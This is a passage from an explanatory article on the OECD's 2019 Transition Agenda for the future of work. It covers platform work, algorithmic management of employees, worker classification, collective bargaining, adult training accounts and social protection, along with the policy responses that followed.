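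Eurofound's survey of 3,830 people who work entirely online, in 15 EU countries, supports both sides. Among those with no other job, 32% were homemakers, 20% students and 16% unemployed, groups that may struggle to find conventional work. Platform earnings averaged €20,000 a year but varied widely, and workers spent a good deal of time unpaid. Eurofound found that 43% worked under what it called comprehensive control, which combines intensive surveillance, game-like rankings and little autonomy, while only 14% had low control. It used a convenience sample, recruiting whoever it could reach, so these percentages may not hold for online workers in general, and they do not cover couriers or drivers.

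### When software does the supervising

Falco also warned about close digital control of workers outside platform work. Warehouse workers, for example, could receive instructions through headphones while software tracked their productivity. Some researchers call this "digital Taylorism", after Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who broke factory work into timed steps. The evidence in 2019 was mixed, and one European study had found that computer use increased workers' autonomy.

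Researchers now call software that does part of a manager's job "algorithmic management". Two large surveys give very different impressions of how common it is. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan.

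Workers in the AIM-WORK survey reported much less digital monitoring and algorithmic management. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that 37% of EU workers had their hours monitored digitally, 24% had their schedules set automatically and 21% had tasks assigned automatically.

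The two surveys are compatible. The managers' answers show how many firms use at least one of 15 tools, which may only log working time and may not reach most staff. The workers' answers are the better guide to how many people the software affects. Software that evaluates workers is also rarer than software that schedules or tracks them. In the four European countries, 35% of managers reported evaluation tools, about half the share that reported instruction or monitoring tools. Although 60% of managers thought that the tools improved their decisions, nearly two-thirds of users had at least one concern, most often that nobody was clearly accountable for the software's mistakes.

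The effect on workers seems to depend on the kind of control. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found more stress and less autonomy among the 7% of EU workers whose location was tracked while software directed their work, a combination typical of transport and mining. They found the same among the 2% who were subject to every form of monitoring and algorithmic management. But they found no significant harm among the 9%, mostly in offices, whose computer activity was monitored and whose performance was rated automatically. A single survey can't show that the software caused the stress, since employers may install it in jobs that were already stressful.

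Among workers in ordinary jobs whom the researchers classed as managed this way, only 2.7% also worked for platforms. The techniques that raised public concern about couriers and drivers in 2019 now reach far more people who have a regular employer.

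## What did the report recommend, and what have governments done?

The OECD's "Transition Agenda for a Future that Works for All" makes recommendations on labour law, collective bargaining, adult learning and social protection. In the editorial, Scarpetta warned governments that small adjustments would not be enough. Governments have since acted in all four areas, most visibly in the European Union. Some of these measures were being prepared before April 2019, so the timing alone doesn't show that the OECD caused them.

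### Labour law: who counts as an employee?

Most labour rights depend on a worker's legal status. Employees generally get the minimum wage, limits on working hours, paid holiday and protection against unfair dismissal, while self-employed people generally do not. This gives some employers a reason to misclassify workers, treating them as self-employed when they really work as employees. Tax can add another reason. In the Netherlands, an employee on the average wage costs about 30% more than a self-employed worker, according to the OECD's *Labour market regulation 4.0* (2019), chapter 4 of the report. Part of the saving comes from missing insurance, as only one in three Dutch own-account workers is insured against being unable to work.

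To decide whether someone is an employee, courts in most countries consider the facts of the work rather than just the written contract, such as who sets the hours, who owns the tools and whether the worker may send a substitute. But a low-paid courier may be reluctant to bring a case, because going to court is expensive and the employer may retaliate. The OECD therefore suggested making the employer prove that a worker is self-employed, cutting court fees, letting unions and labour authorities sue on workers' behalf, and raising penalties. A ruling won by one worker could also apply to everyone in the same position, which would make misclassification much riskier for a large company.

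Some workers are hard to classify. A driver may choose her own hours and own the car, as a business would, but have no say over the fare and no right to send someone else. The OECD called this the "grey zone" and wanted clearer definitions to shrink it. Very precise definitions are simple to apply, but clients can get around them. Italian law presumed employment if two of three conditions held: the work lasted more than eight months of the year, it provided over 80% of the worker's income, and the worker had a workspace at the client's offices. A client could avoid this rule by, for example, having someone work from home and ending the contract after seven months. Broad tests that let a judge weigh all the facts are harder to avoid, but judges may decide similar cases differently.

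The OECD was wary of creating a third legal category, between employee and self-employed, with some of an employee's rights. Italy had created one, which gave employers an incentive to replace ordinary employees with cheaper, less protected workers, and later reforms all but abolished it. In the United Kingdom, people in the intermediate category of "worker" get the minimum wage and holiday pay but no protection against unfair dismissal, and the category may have led people to sue for worker status instead of full employee status. The OECD's alternatives were to extend particular rights to well-defined groups, such as self-employed people in Spain who get at least 75% of their income from one client, or to treat everyone in the grey zone as an employee until someone proves otherwise.

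Health and safety rules and anti-discrimination law are fairly easy to extend to the self-employed. The minimum wage is harder, because clients often pay them by the task. The OECD pointed to existing piece-rate laws, under which the employer works out how much an average person produces in an hour and sets a rate that gives that person at least the minimum wage. If the minimum wage is 12 an hour and an average courier makes four deliveries an hour when not waiting for orders, each delivery must pay at least 3. If couriers spend a third of their shift waiting and that time counts as work, the average drops to 2.67 deliveries an hour and the minimum rate rises to 4.50. If a courier is waiting on two apps at once, it is unclear which one must pay for that time.

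Even workers whose status is clear may have little choice of employer, which gives their employer monopsony power, the power to hold down pay. Economists measure this power by the elasticity of labour supply to a single employer, η, which is roughly the percentage of its workers that the employer would lose by cutting pay by 1%. In the textbook model, an employer that sets pay to maximise profit pays workers a share η/(1 + η) of what the last worker hired brings in, so an elasticity of 9 gives 90%. The OECD cited estimates of between 1 and 2 for Uber drivers, which would imply between half and two-thirds. It also cited estimates as low as 0.1 for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, which would imply 9%. These percentages come from the model and do not measure how much anyone was actually underpaid.

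The OECD wanted authorities to pursue employers who agree not to hire each other's staff, and to limit non-compete clauses, which stop people from working for a rival after they leave. Starr, Prescott and Bishara estimated that these clauses covered almost 30 million American workers, many of them on low pay or without access to trade secrets. Governments could presume that the clauses are abusive in certain jobs, and stop courts from rewriting an unreasonable clause into one they can enforce. Where courts do rewrite them, an employer has little to lose by drafting the harshest version and hoping nobody challenges it.

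The EU's Platform Work Directive of October 2024 is the law that most resembles this advice. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Each country must presume that a platform worker is an employee where the facts point to direction and control, unless the platform proves otherwise. Under the European Commission's 2021 draft, any two of five listed signs of control would have triggered the presumption. The final text drops the list and leaves the test to national law and practice, so protection may vary a good deal between countries. The OECD had asked platforms to give reasons for closing accounts, and the directive goes further by requiring a human to make the decision.

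Results elsewhere have been mixed. In 2019 California wrote into law its supreme court's strict test for who counts as an employee, but voters exempted app-based drivers a year later. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2021 that Uber drivers are "workers", a category between employee and self-employed. The US Federal Trade Commission banned most non-compete clauses in 2024. A federal court in Texas struck down the ban before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

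National law is of limited use when the client, the platform and the worker are in three different countries, so the OECD suggested principles that countries and platforms could sign up to. In June 2025 the annual conference of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, chose to work towards a convention on platform work. The convention would be binding, but only on countries that ratify it. The conference scheduled the final round of negotiation for June 2026.

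### Collective bargaining: a union or a cartel?

Workers can also counter an employer's power by negotiating as a group, but fewer do so than in the past. Between 1985 and 2016, the share of employees who belong to a union fell from 30% to 16% across the OECD, and the share covered by collective agreements fell from 45% to 32%. Non-standard workers are about half as likely as standard employees to be union members. When the OECD compared people of similar age and education in similar jobs, a gap remained in every country but Israel. In 23 of 32 countries, people aged 20 to 34 trusted unions more than those aged 35 to 54 did, so dislike of unions among young people is a poor explanation for low membership.

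Competition law also makes it hard for the self-employed to bargain collectively, because it treats them as businesses, and businesses that agree on prices form a cartel. In 2006 and 2007 associations of Dutch freelancers agreed with an orchestras' association on a minimum fee for substitute musicians. The competition authority warned that this was price-fixing, and the orchestras' association withdrew. In 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that misclassified workers could bargain collectively but that genuinely self-employed people could not.

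The ban on price-fixing protects customers, who would pay more if all the plumbers in a town agreed on a price. But where stand-in violinists can work for only one orchestra, a minimum fee may only offset the orchestra's monopsony power. The OECD wanted to let workers in that position bargain collectively without allowing collusion in general, and it saw two ways to do so. A country can count some workers in the grey zone between employment and self-employment as employees for bargaining only, as Canada has done since the 1960s. Or it can exempt particular groups from the ban, as Ireland did in 2017 for session musicians, voice-over actors and freelance journalists.

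Irish employers and the International Organisation of Employers objected that Ireland's law had unclear criteria for exempting other "fully dependent" self-employed workers, and that the government had to consult only a trade union when applying them. Supporters of wider bargaining rights found the criteria too strict, because someone who works for three platforms can fail the dependency test and still have no say over pay. The law also requires that an exemption have little or no economic effect on the market, even though the agreements it allows are meant to raise pay.

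Some employers support unions. AWVN, a Dutch employers' association, worried in 2018 that the country's bargaining system would not survive without more worker involvement, and proposed offering new staff a free or cheap year of union membership. Bargaining can also give employers benefits other than lower wages. Swedish employers fund job security councils, which they own jointly with the unions and which can start helping people before a layoff takes effect. In exchange, companies may depart from the rule that the last person hired is the first to go. The OECD also wanted more bargaining over training, since only about 15% of firms had an agreement that covered it.

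In September 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that are more generous than the Irish law. They state that EU competition law does not prevent collective agreements for self-employed people without staff who earn at least half their income from one client, work side by side with employees, or work through a platform. The platform criterion covers people who use three apps and may not earn half their income from any one of them. The guidelines bind the Commission but not national courts, and they don't provide a union to negotiate for these workers. An EU directive on minimum wages, also from 2022, requires countries where collective agreements cover less than 80% of workers to draw up a plan to promote collective bargaining.

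### Adult learning: why those who need training get least

About 40% of adults in OECD countries take part in job-related training in a given year, often for only a few hours. Participation is 40 percentage points lower among low-skilled adults than among high-skilled ones, and 30 points lower among workers at high risk of automation than among those in less exposed jobs. Only 35% of own-account workers train, compared with 57% of full-time permanent employees.

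When the OECD compared employees with similar schooling, literacy, occupations and employers, those on fixed-term contracts were about as likely to train as permanent staff. The gap in training between the two groups may therefore have less to do with the contract itself than with who tends to hold it, though temporary staff get less employer-paid training. Part-timers, own-account workers and people in jobs more exposed to automation still trained less after similar adjustments.

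Cost is not the main reason adults don't train. Only 19% of those who had not trained said there was a course they had wanted to take. Among them, lack of time was the most common reason for not taking it, and cost came first only among the unemployed. A subsidy does little for the other 81%, who may see no benefit in training or know of no suitable course. Most employers who offer no training say their staff already have the skills they need or that they prefer initial training such as apprenticeships. Some would rather hire new people.

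The OECD therefore recommended career guidance and information campaigns as well as financial support. It also called for short modules, online and evening courses, training leave, recognition of skills learnt on the job, and incentives for employers to train workers at risk. The quality of training matters too. Much of the training financed by Italy's training funds was compulsory health and safety instruction, which is unlikely to help people change careers.

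A more radical option is the individual learning account, a training entitlement that people keep when they change jobs, become unemployed or work for themselves. Training rights often grow with time spent at one employer, so people who change jobs frequently may never build them up. From 2019, a French account received up to €500 a year, to a maximum of €5,000. For people with low qualifications, the limits were €800 a year and €8,000 in total.

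The main argument against training accounts is that few people use them, and those who do are often not the ones who most need training. In their early years, the French scheme reached about 1.7% of the labour force and the Singaporean scheme about 4.2%. Where everyone is eligible, low-skilled workers take part less than high-skilled ones, partly because account holders have to find and judge courses on their own. Governments can restrict accounts to low-skilled workers, but those workers may then lose their entitlement as they advance, which defeats the accounts' purpose of being portable. Training providers also need supervision, as the failure of a British scheme in the early 2000s showed. The OECD concluded that existing accounts were far too small to raise participation by themselves, and that vulnerable workers would need face-to-face guidance to benefit from them.

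EU governments took up the idea in June 2022, when they adopted a non-binding recommendation that countries consider setting up training accounts for all working-age adults, together with guidance and a register of approved courses. France has since made its own scheme less generous. Since May 2024, most employed users have had to pay about €100 towards a course, while jobseekers are exempt. A flat charge is hardest on low-paid employees, whose participation the OECD most wanted to raise.

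### Social protection: benefits for people who change contracts

People need an income while they retrain, but in most OECD countries fewer than a third of jobseekers receive unemployment benefits. The OECD found that in some countries, such as the Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Portugal and the Slovak Republic, non-standard workers were 40–50% less likely than standard employees to get any income support when out of work. In others, such as Greece, Italy and Spain, non-standard workers who do get support often receive much less.

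The gap is widest for the self-employed, who had no unemployment cover in 11 of 28 countries. Insuring them is difficult because they have no employer to pay the employer's contribution or confirm a dismissal, and officials can't easily tell a lack of customers from a lack of effort.

The OECD urged governments to reconsider voluntary membership in insurance schemes, which tends to attract the people most likely to claim. When Canada offered self-employed workers insurance for parental leave, sickness and family care, over three-quarters of the first year's claims were for maternity and parental benefits, and premiums covered less than a third of the cost. If such a scheme has to fund itself, premiums rise, low-risk members leave, and premiums rise again.

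A hypothetical worker, Marta, can help explain the report's other main proposals. In the two years before she lost her last job, she worked for seven months as a hotel receptionist, eight as a self-employed courier and four on a temporary contract in a warehouse. Her country pays unemployment benefit to employees who have contributed for at least 12 of the previous 24 months.

Marta worked for 19 months but gets nothing, because only her 11 months as an employee count. With portable entitlements, contributions from all her jobs would go towards the same total, and she would qualify. This works only if she also paid contributions as a courier, which is another argument for making contributions compulsory.

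Without portable entitlements, Marta has to apply for means-tested assistance, which in her country goes to people with an income below 1,000 a month. She earned 1,800 a month until her warehouse job ended two months ago, and has earned nothing since. Her average income over the past 12 months is 1,500, which is too high, but over the past three months it is 600, which is low enough to qualify. Faster means-testing uses the shorter period, and it should also take account of what the rest of the family earns now. But a well-paid freelancer who sends two invoices a year could also qualify between them.

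More universal support would involve no test. If Marta has a child and her country pays child benefit to every family, she keeps receiving it through all three jobs and the gap after them. Universal support also goes to people who don't need it, so the OECD recommended it only as budgets allow and as an addition to existing benefits. It rejected replacing most benefits with a universal basic income, which would either be very expensive or leave some of the most vulnerable people worse off.

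Spain made unemployment insurance compulsory for the self-employed in early 2019, and Ireland opened its jobseeker's benefit to them that November. In the same month, EU governments adopted a recommendation on access to social protection, which calls for compulsory cover for employees but accepts voluntary cover for the self-employed. That is a weak standard, given Canada's experience. In response to the pandemic in 2020, the United States paid emergency unemployment benefits to self-employed and platform workers, and the United Kingdom paid the self-employed grants based on past profits. Both governments reached people outside standard employment within months, and ended the programmes in 2021.

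### Who would pay, and how did the unions respond?

Much of the agenda would cost governments little, including clearer labour law, stronger bargaining rights and action against collusion between employers. The OECD expected some measures to raise tax revenue by reducing the number of misclassified workers. Adult learning and social protection are expensive, and the overview chapter gives no total cost for them. The OECD advised governments to review their existing spending first and to expect an argument over who should pay for the rest. Employers and workers would share the cost of training. Scarpetta also pointed to international efforts against tax evasion and avoidance as a possible source of revenue, and suggested that governments could sell permits for automated operations such as driverless trucks.

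The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), through which national union federations advise the OECD, responded in *OECD's Employment Outlook calls for a "Transition Agenda that Works for All"* (2019). TUAC welcomed the agenda, which it had been requesting for years, and the advice on misclassification. But it wanted more detail on how governments would finance and run the funds that help people move between jobs, and it asked for a stronger link to the shift to a low-carbon economy.

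TUAC also thought that the OECD had understated the value of industry-wide agreements. A small firm may be unable to afford training, or reluctant to train people who could leave for a competitor, but an industry-wide agreement can include every firm. Sweden's job security councils are evidence for TUAC's argument, because they spread the cost of layoffs across a sector.

TUAC's other main objection was to a passage in which the OECD praised diversity and "continuous innovation" in employment contracts for giving both sides flexibility. TUAC replied that in practice firms use novel contracts to escape existing obligations, and that without explicit safeguards the advice could lead to a race to the bottom. This is a little unfair to the OECD, which called for adequate rights for all workers, whatever their contract, in the same chapter. But Italy's third category, which the OECD cited as a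 warning, is a good example of what TUAC feared.
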